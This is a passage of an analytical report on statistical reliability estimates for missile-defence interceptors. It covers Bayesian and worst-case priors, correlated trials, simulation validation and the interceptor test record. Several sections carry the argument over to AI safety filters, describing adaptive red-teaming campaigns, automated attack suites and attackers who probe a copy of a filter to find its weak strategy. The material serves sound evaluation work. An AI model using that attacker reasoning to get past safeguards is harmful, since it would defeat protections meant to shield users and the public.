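Buontempo illustrates the benefit of prior knowledge with 30 simulated tests of a system whose true reliability is 0.75. The prior puts 90% probability on values between 0.5 and 0.95. The Bayesian interval starts out much narrower than the classical one, and the two converge as tests accumulate. But this prior is centered near the true value, so the example shows how much a good prior helps. An engineer with data from five flights has little way to tell whether the prior is good.

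One way to limit the danger is to use strong priors only for quantities that engineers know about. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) discusses a US Navy stock of about 20,000 missiles. The Navy had launched 1,940 of them, and three rocket motors had failed catastrophically. Engineers suspected that the bond between propellant and casing weakened with age, and they wanted to know what share of motors would fail within 20 years of manufacture. The data alone gave an interval from 2.3% to 99.99%. In the fitted curve, failures also rose with age far more steeply than they do in most wear mechanisms. Experience with such mechanisms can justify a strong prior on the steepness, and Tian and colleagues combine it with a vague prior on the other parameter, for which engineers have no comparable experience.

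When a system has several versions, a hierarchical model uses the data to estimate how much one version's results should count for another. Buontempo describes its use for the Stryker family of army vehicles. Interceptors also come in several versions, but a handful of flights each provides little information about how alike the versions are.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Few engineers could defend every detail of the Beta(18, 2) prior, which assigns a probability to every range of reliability. But an engineer may be able to defend a single statement, such as a 75% chance that the interceptor meets a design goal of 95% reliability. Of the infinitely many priors consistent with that statement, conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference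 Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general account of the method, which grew out of work on safety-critical software.

Suppose the claim is that reliability is at least 80%. The worst prior places the favourable 75% of its probability at exactly 95% reliability, because a safeguard that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good ones to pass the tests. It places the other 25% just below 80%, because a safeguard that only just misses the requirement is the hardest of the bad ones to expose. After n clean flights, the probability that the claim is true is

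0.75 × 0.95^n / (0.75 × 0.95^n + 0.25 × 0.80^n)

This comes to 88% after five successful flights and 94% after ten. Any other prior that fits the engineer's statement gives a result at least as high. If the engineer could not defend any favourable statement, the 0.75 would be replaced by zero, and the result would stay at zero however many flights succeeded.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies the method to a protection system that acts only when something goes wrong. The assessor starts 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. By the same formula, reaching 95% confidence takes about 20,500 tests without a failure, compared with 29,956 for the classical bound. Even with the worst-case prior, the assessor needs about a third fewer tests because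 they started with real evidence.

The most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another, as Salako and Muhammad point out. Suppose the engineer with the 75% statement has seen five clean flights and wants to know the probability that the next five will succeed. The lowest probability that fits the statement is 72%, and it comes from a prior that puts the doubtful 25% at a failure rate of about 18.5%. That rate is the worst case because a much worse interceptor would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next five flights too.

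### When more clean tests lower confidence

All of this assumes independent trials. In the previous section, flights from the same batch counted for less because they shared a cause of failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) covers the case of an assessor who thinks the trials are probably independent but is not sure.

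They use a model due to Klotz with two unknowns. One is x, the probability that any given trial fails, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean trials is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, all trials have the same outcome, and the probability of a clean record is 1 − x for any number of trials.

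An assessor who allows some probability of positive dependence between trials has to consider that a poor safeguard could happen to pass every test. Suppose the engineer with the 75% statement adds a 5% probability of such dependence. The worst prior assigns that 5% to a safeguard with a reliability just under 80% whose trials either all pass or all fail, and the denominator of the earlier formula becomes 0.75 × 0.95^n + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80^n. The table compares the lowest confidence in 80% reliability with and without the 5% probability of dependence.

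| Clean flights | Trials certainly independent | 5% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 85% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% |
| 20 | 99% | 86% |
| 36 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 46% |

Confidence peaks at 88% after 13 clean flights, falls back to its starting level by the 36th, and keeps falling towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens in their set-up whenever there is a nonzero probability of positive dependence.

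This surprising result arises because a safeguard with 95% reliability and independent trials has only a 16% chance of passing 36 in a row, while the poor safeguard whose trials all agree has an 80% chance. A record that is too good for the design goal therefore starts to favour the explanation that the safeguard could not have failed the tests. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or that the procedure for checking results may miss failures.

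If the assessor can defend some prior probability that the system has no faults, clean tests do not eventually count against it, because a perfect system always passes. Confidence instead levels off, approaching about 93% with a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 5% doubt about independence. Salako and Zhao make this case for nuclear protection systems simple enough to be free of faults, but not for self-driving cars, which an AI filter resembles in this respect. They also find that, over a long test, a few failures can support more confidence than none. A failure followed by a success rules out the possibility that all trials come out the same way, which is the worst explanation for a clean record.

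The eventual decline in confidence depends on a deliberately harsh prior, in which a good interceptor is never more than 95% reliable. The decline would start later if the prior allowed some chance of a much better interceptor. For someone with five or ten flights, the ceiling on confidence matters more than the decline. Under these assumptions, a 5% doubt about the tests keeps confidence below 89% no matter how many clean flights follow. To raise that ceiling, testers would need to check whether the tests are hard enough and whether the scoring catches failures.

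### How simulation enters

To build a simulation, an analyst writes a model of how the safeguard and the attack behave, then calibrates it by estimating its unknown quantities from real tests. The analyst uses the model to predict what would happen under untested conditions, and checks some of those predictions with further real tests to learn where the model is reliable.

Simulated results can also be used to build a prior, and Buontempo reports that IDA was starting to do this for an army combat vehicle. It is hard to decide how much weight those results should get. Suppose a model produces 900 successes in 1,000 simulated intercepts. If an engineer counts each run as a real flight, the prior is Beta(900, 100), and five failures in five real flights would lower the mean only from 90% to 89.6%. If fifty runs count as one flight, the prior is Beta(18, 2), and the same five failures lower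 the mean to 72%. The engineer can't work out the right ratio of runs to flights from the simulation itself. More runs reduce the random error in the model's output, but they don't correct errors in the model.

With enough flights, validation could show whether a model's predictions are accurate, but a few flights can easily miss a large error. Suppose a model predicts 90% reliability when the truth is 60%. An analyst who rejects the model only if it gives less than a 5% chance of at least as many misses as were observed needs to see three or more misses in five flights. At a true reliability of 60%, that happens 32% of the time, so the model passes validation about two times in three.

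A missile test flight gives much more information when analysts measure how close it came to failing and why, instead of recording only a hit or a miss. The Navy's programme for Trident II, its submarine-launched nuclear missile, is the best developed example. Levy (2005) describes it in *The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems*, writing from inside the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which assesses the missile's accuracy, or how far a warhead lands from its aim point.

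During a test flight, the missile relays signals from GPS satellites to stations on land and at sea. Analysts later reconstruct the missile's path and combine it with the missile's own data in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The filter estimates individual guidance errors, such as gyroscope drift. The analysts then calculate the effect of these errors along the trajectory to check whether they account for the observed miss.

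The analysts then pool the data from all the flights. A gyroscope drifts according to the same physics on short and long trajectories, so flights that differ in range and direction can all help estimate the same parameters. The analysts choose the parameter values that make the combined data most probable and calculate how uncertain those values remain. When they use the model to predict accuracy on a trajectory that no missile has flown, they include that uncertainty by giving the prediction an interval.

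Much of this depends on the size of the programme. By 2005 the laboratory had processed more than 180 flights, about 100 of them by Trident II, and the evaluations took some 220 staff-years a year. The Navy also fires randomly selected missiles throughout the system's life. The government first decides how precisely it needs to know the missile's performance, then works out how many flights and instruments that takes. Outsiders cannot check how well the predictions have held up, because the requirements are classified and Levy is describing his own laboratory's work.

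Levy nevertheless states that simulations alone provide no new information, and that other data would have to make up for cuts in flight testing, for example from ground tests that reproduce the heat and vibration of flight. In 2005 he thought the Trident approach could in principle extend to missile defence, but only with a fundamental change in how defensive systems are tested. Even with more instruments, missile defence would still differ from Trident because an enemy designs the missile that an interceptor has to hit, while Trident aims at a fixed point on the ground.

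### The record of the ground-based interceptor

The American system against long-range missiles is much harder to test as a whole. It spans 15 time zones and combines data from seven types of sensor, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS. It has also had few intercept tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts eight successes in 17 tests between October 1999 and the end of 2015, one fewer success than the agency counts.

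In the disputed test of September 2006, the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow. The agency counted the test as a success, partly because an intercept was not a primary objective of the flight. The Pentagon's test director told Congress in 2012 that the blow would not have destroyed the warhead.

Three successful intercepts have followed, in May 2017, March 2019 (a test with two interceptors) and December 2023. If the 2019 test counts as one trial, the record through fiscal 2025 is 11 successes in 20 on the stricter count and 12 in 20 on the agency's. The exact 95% intervals are 32% to 77% and 36% to 81%, respectively. No ground-based interceptor attempted an intercept in fiscal 2025. DOT&E lists a June 2025 test in which a new radar tracked a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile and the system simulated the intercept.

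On their own, the last four attempts, all successful, give a lower bound of only 0.47 on the success rate. A defender of the system could fairly argue for counting only these attempts because the early prototypes are obsolete, but even 0.47 is too high, since the count was chosen to start just after a failed test.

DOT&E has said for two decades that the flights are too few to show how well the system works. Its fiscal 2004 assessment, in a copy held by GlobalSecurity.org, found that DOT&E could not characterise the system's capabilities with confidence because data from full-system tests were limited. At a 2009 U.S. House hearing, members heard that the office had concluded for the third year running that flight testing "will not support a high level of confidence" in the system.

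The official wording later became more favourable. After the 2017 test against a target of intercontinental range, the trade site ExecutiveGov reported that a Pentagon memo said the system could protect the country from multiple missiles with basic countermeasures. The assessment for fiscal 2025 still says that the system "has demonstrated the capability" to stop a small number of them. This means that the system can work, but it gives no probability that it will. Levy likewise writes that a few successes show only that success is possible.

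The shorter-range SM-3 interceptor has a better record but the same statistical problem. In its assessment for fiscal 2024, DOT&E found that two versions met their reliability requirements, but there had been too few live firings to establish this with statistical confidence.

### The case for simulation, and what flights revealed

Because the Pentagon can run few flight tests, it uses them to validate models and relies on the models for everything else. The Missile Defense Agency's *Test and Targets* calls models and simulations cost-effective and says that repeated runs provide "a statistical determination of effectiveness". Ground tests connect real hardware to simulated threats and cover conditions that would cost too much to reproduce in flight. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* also calls simulation a powerful tool for widening the scope of an evaluation, provided it has been verified, validated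 and accredited. Accreditation is an official finding that a model is good enough for a stated use.

The argument for using models is sound as far as it goes, since nobody will test the system against twenty missiles at once and any estimate for a large attack has to come from a model. But validation of the models has been weak. By 2008 only two intercept tests had produced complete data from the interceptor and its kill vehicle, so even successful flights improved the models less than they should have. In 2016 the lack of accredited models still limited how DOT&E could use ground tests in a quantitative evaluation. Independent testers first accredited several models of the long-range system for ground testing in fiscal 2019, but DOT&E said a quantitative evaluation would require more work.

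By fiscal 2024, over 90% of the weapon and sensor models used in the ground tests were accredited. But DOT&E judged the simulation of the whole missile defence system inadequate for operational assessments because it left out newer threats and the debris from earlier intercepts, among other things. Validating the debris models requires flight tests against targets with realistic payloads. In the same year, the agency withdrew funding from a digital simulation of the entire system.

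According to the assessment for fiscal 2025, the latest available, the agency did not restore the money. DOT&E maintains that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. It also rejected a version of the agency's test plan in December 2024 because the plan lacked resources for future flights. Since then the agency has begun to plan more frequent tests and has received money to replace one of the ships it needs for them.

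In November 2023 the Army assessed a new air-defence radar in a three-day simulated battle, using unaccredited models. DOT&E rejected the assessment as a measure of operational performance because it could not tell whether the results represented reality, a problem accreditation is meant to prevent.

The flights also covered a narrow range of conditions. As of 2016, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, sunlight had illuminated the target in every intercept test except one. In the exception, a 2002 night launch, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster and never observed the target. Three of the first four successes claimed for the operational interceptor also involved relatively slow closing speeds, because the paths of interceptor and target crossed at a wide angle. Checking a model against those flights therefore does little to show whether it is accurate for a fast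 approach in the dark.

Several failures had causes that were not in the models. In January 2010 a target rocket threw out lumps of material near the end of its burn, and the unexpected clutter shut down the main radar. On the same flight a thruster in the kill vehicle failed because a worker had left out a locking wire. In 2013 a leaking battery apparently shut down the flight computer, although ground tests could not reproduce the fault and a Pentagon official doubted that the leak was the cause.

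The most instructive failure came in December 2010, when vibration from the kill vehicle's thrusters disrupted its guidance unit shortly before the intercept. The agency had first seen signs of the problem in 2001, and they had appeared in nine tests by the end of 2010. Engineers had attributed them to electromagnetic interference because their test equipment could not detect or reproduce such rapid vibration. Boeing later had to build a new test rig to help confirm the cause. The thrusters and the guidance unit could both work when tested separately, so multiplying component reliabilities would have missed the fault. By the time of the failure, ten interceptors with the new kill vehicle were in their silos. Demonstrating that the design could hit a target and repairing the interceptors already built cost at least $1.98 billion.

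Simulations can discover some unknown failure modes, although the Union of Concerned Scientists concludes from cases like these that they cannot. Ground tests had caught other faults in the same guidance unit and delayed its first flight, and in fiscal 2025 a rehearsal before a series of ground tests exposed many integration problems. A simulation can reveal unexpected interactions between things that its builders included, especially if some of them are real hardware, but it cannot reveal an effect that the equations leave out and the hardware on the bench is never exposed to.

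### Threats that the builders left out

The same limit applies to the attacker's side of a simulation. A missile defence model contains only the enemy missiles that analysts have specified. DOT&E notes that a new threat model can take several years to build. It wants the agency to develop parametric threats, which would let testers quickly change features such as speed or shape and try many variants. This would help against variants of a known missile, but analysts would still decide which features can vary and how far.

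Automated attack suites for AI models are simulations of attackers in this sense. Rerunning the four families of attack from the 2026 study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would narrow the uncertainty about those four but provide no direct evidence about a fifth. Attack software that rewrites its own prompts can produce inputs that no person wrote, but its builders choose the methods it starts from and the score it optimizes. If a developer turns the results into a prior for reliability against outside attackers, a and b are counts of successes and failures against attacks that those attackers may never use.

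## Why the estimate fails when the attacker adapts

The binomial and Bayesian calculations both assume that the attack in one trial does not depend on the results of earlier trials. But attackers usually switch to another kind of attack after a safeguard stops them, and repeat an attack that got through. The probability of failure then changes from one attempt to the next, so a good record may be weak evidence of how the safeguard will perform against later attempts.

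### Trials that depend on earlier results

Let s(a) again be the probability that the safeguard stops an attack of type a. If the attack is fixed, every trial draws its type from the same shares w(a), so the probability of failure is the same each time:

p = Σ w(a) × (1 − s(a)), summed over all types a

An adaptive attacker chooses the type for trial t after seeing the history H, which consists of all the earlier attacks and their outcomes. If π(a | H) is the probability that the attacker picks type a after that history, the probability of failure in trial t is

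p_t = Σ π(a | H) × (1 − s(a))

The formula (1 − p)^n requires trials to be independent and identically distributed. These trials are not identically distributed because H grows with each one, so p_t can change. They are not independent because H includes earlier outcomes, so a failure in one trial changes the probability of failure in the next.

When the attacker adapts, the pooled rate, which is total successes divided by total trials, does not estimate any lasting property of the safeguard. It averages s(a), the rate at which the safeguard stops attacks of type a, over whatever mixture of attacks the attacker happened to choose. Another attacker would choose a different mixture, and so would the same attacker a week later. Adaptation does not change s(a) itself, so an engineer who has tested one type of attack twenty times still has a valid estimate for that type.

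### Twenty strategies

Suppose attackers have twenty strategies to choose from. The safeguard blocks nineteen of them 99% of the time and the twentieth only 20% of the time. A tester who picks a strategy at random for each trial measures the average block rate, which is (19 × 0.99 + 0.20) / 20, or 95%. The safeguard has a 60% chance of blocking all the attacks in ten such trials, and in 90% of those cases the tester never tried the weak strategy.

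An attacker who tries each strategy once has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. About one in eight first successes is a fluke with a strategy the safeguard usually blocks, which the attacker can discover by repeating that strategy a few times. Once the attacker settles on the strategy the safeguard usually fails to block, the safeguard's reliability is 20%. Over the next twenty attempts, this attacker can expect sixteen successes, compared with one for an attacker who still chooses at random.

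The pooled rate now depends mainly on how many attempts are counted, even though the safeguard itself hasn't changed. If the attacker tries all twenty strategies once and then uses only the weak one, the safeguard's expected success rate is 95% after 20 attempts, 35% after 100 and about 22% after 1,000.

More random tests would not correct the tester's error. After 1,000 random tests, the tester would expect about 50 failures and would report 95% reliability with a narrow interval. About 40 of those failures would come from the weak strategy, so the tester could find it by sorting the results by strategy. Sorting can only find weak strategies that are already on the tester's list.

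### What a clean record implies about other attacks

A test record with no failures limits the failure rate under the distribution of tested attacks, Q. Kaur shows that it puts no limit on the failure rate under the distribution of real attacks, P, unless the analyst adds an assumption that links P and Q.

One such assumption is that no type of attack is more than k times as common among real attacks as among the tests. The failure rate under P is then at most k times the failure rate under Q. In the example, an attacker who moves entirely to one strategy makes it twenty times as common as it was in the tests. Ten clean tests limit the failure rate under Q to 26%, and twenty times 26% is more than 100%, so the tests put no limit on this attacker's success rate. To show that the rate is below 5%, the tester would need a limit of 0.25% under Q, which takes 1,197 clean tests. If the attacker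 uses a type of attack that the tests left out, k is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot air-defence system had hit 17 out of 17 missile targets on the test range (Lewis and Gronlund, 2002, *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency’s “Endgame Success” Argument*), which gives an exact 95% lower bound of 84% on its hit rate. Those targets had flown more slowly and on predictable paths, whereas the Iraqi Scud missiles it met in the war broke apart and swerved as they re-entered the atmosphere. Lewis and Gronlund conclude that Patriot completely failed to destroy the Scuds. A congressional investigation, quoted in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), found little evidence that it had hit more than a few. Iraq apparently did not intend the break-up as a countermeasure, but an attacker who knew the test record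 could look for such a change on purpose.

### What attackers learn

Someone attacking an AI filter learns from each refusal. A government planning a missile attack can't get that feedback without starting a war, but it can read about the tests. GAO and DOT&E publish regular reports on the American system, and an adversary can learn from them which countermeasures the system has never faced. The Missile Defense Agency wants foreign governments to notice the tests. Lamb and colleagues quote its view that testing sends the international community "a credible message" about what the defence can do.

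Attackers also study the safeguard's design, and companies publish papers on how their classifiers work. Engineers have long distrusted safeguards that depend on secrecy. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper on the economics of computer security, traces the debate over such secrecy back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Secrecy may still delay an attacker, but a test result obtained while the design was secret may not hold once attackers learn the design.

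Attempts that the defender never sees distort the estimate most. Anyone who buys a copy of a program can search it for flaws at home. According to Lamb and colleagues, a country might need a flight test to be sure that decoys built to look like a warhead will work, but a ground facility, where nobody would observe the test, would be adequate for testing a balloon that encloses the warhead. In the example with twenty strategies, an attacker who has practised on an exact copy of the safeguard has an 80% chance of getting through on the first real attempt. Until then, the defender's records would contain no failures or other warning.

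### The campaign as the unit of trial

Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial when the expert revises each prompt based on the previous answer. A second trial must start over with a different person or a different random seed and carry nothing over from the first. By that standard, red-teamers who share notes during an exercise are not running independent trials.

Choosing the wrong unit changes the estimate a great deal. Suppose five independent red-teamers send 200 prompts each and none of them breaks the filter. The 95% lower bound on reliability is 99.7% if an analyst counts 1,000 prompts, but 55% if the analyst counts five campaigns. The 99.7% figure does not describe any attacker, because the prompts were neither independent nor alike. Kaur considers choosing the wrong unit the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

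Each campaign can provide more evidence than a fixed prompt, which can make up for the smaller count. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts with no harmful answers, assuming that unsafe models answer harmfully 1 time in 1,000 and acceptable ones 1 time in 2,000. Kaur thinks the most important open question for the theory is how well adaptive search finds very rare failures.

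The analyst also has to state how long a campaign lasts. In the example, the safeguard survives 54% of campaigns in which the attacker tries ten different strategies, but only 17% of those in which the attacker tries all twenty. A bound from two-day campaigns doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps going for a month.

### Decoys and scripted intercept tests

Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019) explains that the kill vehicle sees both as points of light until a second or two before impact, when it is too late to change course by much. It therefore has to tell them apart by their brightness and how that brightness fluctuates. An attacker can release balloons that resemble the warhead, or hide the warhead inside one. *Countermeasures* (Sessler,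 Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), by a study group of scientists and engineers, described in detail how relatively simple measures could defeat the system the United States was then planning.

The testers had already seen this problem in 1997 and 1998, when two kill vehicles flew past a group of objects to observe them and could not distinguish some of the decoys from the mock warhead. Wright reports that later intercept tests left those decoys out. In the first intercept test, in October 1999, the balloon appeared about six times as bright as the warhead, and the kill vehicle carried advance information on how each object would look. When the balloon failed to deploy properly in a July 2000 test, General Kadish said on camera that this was "a problem for the system that we didn't expect".

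Later tests were not much harder. The 2006 and 2007 tests used no balloons, and in its own report on the 2014 test, the agency rated the difficulty of telling the objects apart as near the minimum. Early plans included a tumbling warhead, whose brightness would fluctuate, but by January 2019 the agency had not tried one. In terms of the example, the testers found a weak strategy and went on testing the others.

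Small departures from the plan have caused interceptors to miss even without a clever opponent. In a 1992 test of an earlier interceptor, the decoy and the target were farther apart than planned, and the sensor detected the target about 0.2 seconds late. According to Lewis and Gronlund, the kill vehicle had 0.8 seconds to change course but needed at least 0.9, so it flew between the two objects.

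Defenders plan to make up for misses by firing several interceptors. At the 55% hit rate of the 20 intercept tests, four independent shots would stop 96% of warheads. But if all four kill vehicles choose the same wrong object half the time, the figure falls to 48%, and further shots at that object barely help. The United States also has too few interceptors to fire at every object. Lamb and colleagues expect four or five to be fired at each object that might be a warhead, so the country's 44 interceptors would cover eleven objects at most, and one missile could release more balloons than that.

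The Missile Defense Agency replies that it plans its tests with the Pentagon's independent testers, that the soldiers who operate the system make sure the tests reflect real constraints, and that its targets and countermeasures are "threat-representative". It described its successful May 2017 test as "exactly the scenario" to expect in an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* (2018) disputes that description. Former congressman John Tierney objects, in an article excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the defenders learn a test's timing and other details in advance.

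The agency's better argument is that the early tests were mainly meant to establish that one object could hit another at such speeds. Easy decoys made sense for that, and even Lewis and Gronlund allow that such limits may suit an early stage of development. North Korea has not yet demonstrated countermeasures on a long-range missile, although American intelligence agencies think it has probably developed some. Lamb and colleagues accept that the complete system may offer some protection against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures. These points support a claim about the simplest attacks, but not about an adversary who has read the test reports. As of 2021, no flight test of the system had included complex countermeasures.

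### One flaw against a million

Anderson argued that attackers have a statistical advantage even when defenders work much harder. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, a defender, tests for the equivalent of 10 million. In a year Paddy can expect to find one bug, since 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1. Brian can expect to find 10,000, but that is 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's.

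Anderson's paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs found in a year and a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them, but these figures do not follow from its other numbers. Correcting them strengthens his argument. Anderson thought Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but the chance by then would be only about 10%.

The attacker's advantage depends on the program having many flaws, so that different searchers find different ones. If the program had a hundred such bugs instead of a million, Paddy would need about 10,000 years to find one. Anderson thinks it would change little if only 1% of the bugs affected security, because Paddy could make up for it with a hundred helpers or by trading with other attackers. He suggests that a single improvement might help the defender by removing a large class of bugs. Engineers might also make the part that matters for security small enough to search completely,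 but he doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

A filter that has to judge anything a person can type looks more like Anderson's large program than like a small component that engineers can search completely. Nobody has counted the filter's flaws, so his numbers can't be applied to it. But as in his example, the defender's total testing effort matters less than the chance that it covered the particular flaw an attacker will find.

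### Reporting the weakest strategy

A defender who cannot predict the attacker's choice can report worst-case reliability, which is 20% in the example. This figure does not depend on w(a), so it stays the same when attackers switch between listed strategies.

To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard stops each of twenty strategies at least 95% of the time, a tester can run 59 trials per strategy and require the safeguard to succeed in all 1,180. The tester doesn't need to correct for testing twenty strategies, because a safeguard that stops any one of them less than 95% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing that strategy's 59 trials. At $250 million a flight, the programme would cost $295 billion. It would also reject nearly every good safeguard, since even one that stops each strategy 99% of the time would have only about a seven in a million chance of passing all 1,180 trials.

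A tester could allow some failures and run more trials, but the estimate would still depend on which strategies were on the list. The safeguard's lowest reliability across twenty strategies doesn't limit how much lower it could be against a twenty-first.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

The alternative is to predict which strategy attackers will choose. Many official assessments of terrorism have multiplied three numbers for each target: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such methods, including one used by the US Department of Homeland Security, can fail to direct resources to where they reduce risk most.

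A building with two doors shows one way the estimate can fail. An attacker gets through an unguarded door 80% of the time and a guarded one 20% of the time, and the only guard stands at door B. Past attackers chose door A nine times out of ten. With those shares as the threat, the formula gives a 74% chance that an attack succeeds now and a 26% chance if the guard moves to A. But once the guard moves, the attackers notice, nine out of ten of them choose B, and the chance returns to 74%. The 26% estimate was wrong because it assumed the attackers' choices were fixed, when they depended on where the guard stood.

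Cox's alternative, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best outcome. For the two doors, the defender does best by choosing the guard's position at random each day. If attackers cannot see where the guard is, either door gives them a 50% chance.

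Modeling an attacker's best response requires knowing what the attacker wants and believes. Game theory, the usual tool for such problems, often assumes that both sides know this about each other. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) calls that assumption unrealistic. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposes a method that treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. The method combines statistical risk analysis with game theory to advise one side, using only what that side knows. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out that it does not look for an equilibrium between the players.

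The analyst starts with probability distributions for the attacker's values, abilities and beliefs. She draws one possible attacker from them, works out which attack that attacker would prefer against a given defence d, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that lead to attack a is her estimate of p(a | d), the probability of that attack given that defence. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) describes this as the step where the attacker's aims enter the defender's calculation. She then computes the expected result for each defence and chooses the defence with the best one. The formula with three factors left out the fact that p(a | d) changes with the defence.

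For the twenty strategies, let k now be the probability that an attacker knows which one is weak, and assume that everyone else picks at random. Expected reliability is 0.20k + 0.95(1 − k):

| Probability that the attacker knows the weak strategy | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% |

The model makes the assumption explicit, but ten clean tests of the safeguard give no information about k. Analysts have to estimate k from intelligence, records of past attacks or expert judgement.

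Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, doubt that experts can supply such numbers. Attackers often know things that defenders do not, and Brown and Cox argue that nobody can calculate a valid probability for a choice that rests on knowledge they lack. If an analyst spreads probability over twenty strategies and the attacker has found a twenty-first, the analyst has given that strategy no probability at all. Brown and Cox were replying to Barry Ezell, who defends probabilistic methods. In a later chapter of *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell and his co-authors justify using those methods for terrorism, acknowledge their limits, and propose testing several approaches alongside each other.

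Their disagreement matters most when a single number decides whether a safeguard is good enough. A rough model of the attacker may be enough to compare two defences if the same defence comes out ahead for every plausible k. Modellers have applied adversarial risk analysis to piracy, counterterrorism and cybersecurity, but these applications do not show that the predicted attacks took place. Red-teaming is a partial check because it replaces the imagined attacker with a person who can surprise the analyst. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* suggests it as an improvement on exercises in which defenders respond to scripted attacks.

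### Attackers with limited skill, money and information

Attackers are rarely as capable as a worst-case calculation assumes. In April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel after giving advance warning. About half reportedly failed at launch or in flight, and Lamb and colleagues estimate that the defences intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest. A planner who had assumed 120 working missiles and no warning would have badly overestimated the attack.

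In *The worst truism in information security*, the security engineer Alex Gaynor argues against the saying that attackers need to find only one flaw while defenders must be perfect. Every large system has flaws, so by that standard none is secure, and the saying doesn't help anyone choose between them. In his view, defenders win when breaking in undetected would cost an attacker more than the attacker would gain. If defenders monitor the system, the attacker may be the one who has to be perfect, because a single mistake could expose them.

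In the example with twenty strategies, an attacker who tries each strategy once breaks the safeguard 83% of the time if there is no detection. If every blocked attempt has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, say because the company closes the account, the figure falls to 39%. With a 50% chance, it falls to 10%. So a reliability estimate that ignores detection can be far too low for a service that monitors its users.

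These gains disappear if the attacker can practise in private, because the first attempt the defender sees is then likely to succeed. They also shrink if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

Attackers' limited skill protects a safeguard less when many people attack and one success is enough. If only one attacker in a hundred could find the weak strategy, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attackers could, and that person can tell the others. A government that lacks the skill to develop countermeasures can also buy them. In 1999 American intelligence agencies thought Russia and China would probably be willing to sell countermeasure technology to countries with new missile programmes.

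Overestimating the other side does harm too. Lamb and colleagues describe how missile planners, who have to look twenty years ahead, tend to assume the worst, which speeds up the arms race between attack and defence. Fear that defences might stop some missiles was one reason why both Cold War superpowers ended up with over 10,000 deployed strategic warheads apiece.

The objection is correct that a worst-case figure should not be treated as the expected damage. But that does not justify using the average from random tests, which assumes that attackers learn nothing. A more useful estimate would specify the attacker's assumed skill, time and access. Gaynor himself wants defenders to use red-teaming to measure how hard a safeguard is to break, because developers tend to overestimate the difficulty. He also warns that a defender who underestimates the attacker can reason rigorously and still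 reach a wrong conclusion.

### Records that look too bad

Pooled results can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. After 100 attempts by the attacker who settled on the weak strategy, the safeguard's measured reliability was 35%, but its reliability against careless users who pick strategies at random is still 95%. Red-teamers deliberately concentrate on whatever works, which produces similar results, so we can infer little about ordinary misuse from their success rate.

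Picking out the worst result from a few tests has a similar effect. Suppose a safeguard stops each of twenty strategies 90% of the time, and each strategy is tested five times. There is an 82% chance that the safeguard will stop at least one strategy three times or fewer, an apparent reliability of 60% or less. A tester who reported that strategy as the weakest point would be mistaking bad luck for a weakness. Testing the strategy again would usually reveal the mistake.

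Kadish made a related argument that many interceptor failures were only quality control problems. If engineers have since corrected those faults, counting the old failures makes the current interceptor look worse than it is. Lewis and Gronlund put the overall success rate of interceptors of this type at 11 in 27, or 41%, when Kadish testified in 2002. Some of those tests dated from the 1980s.

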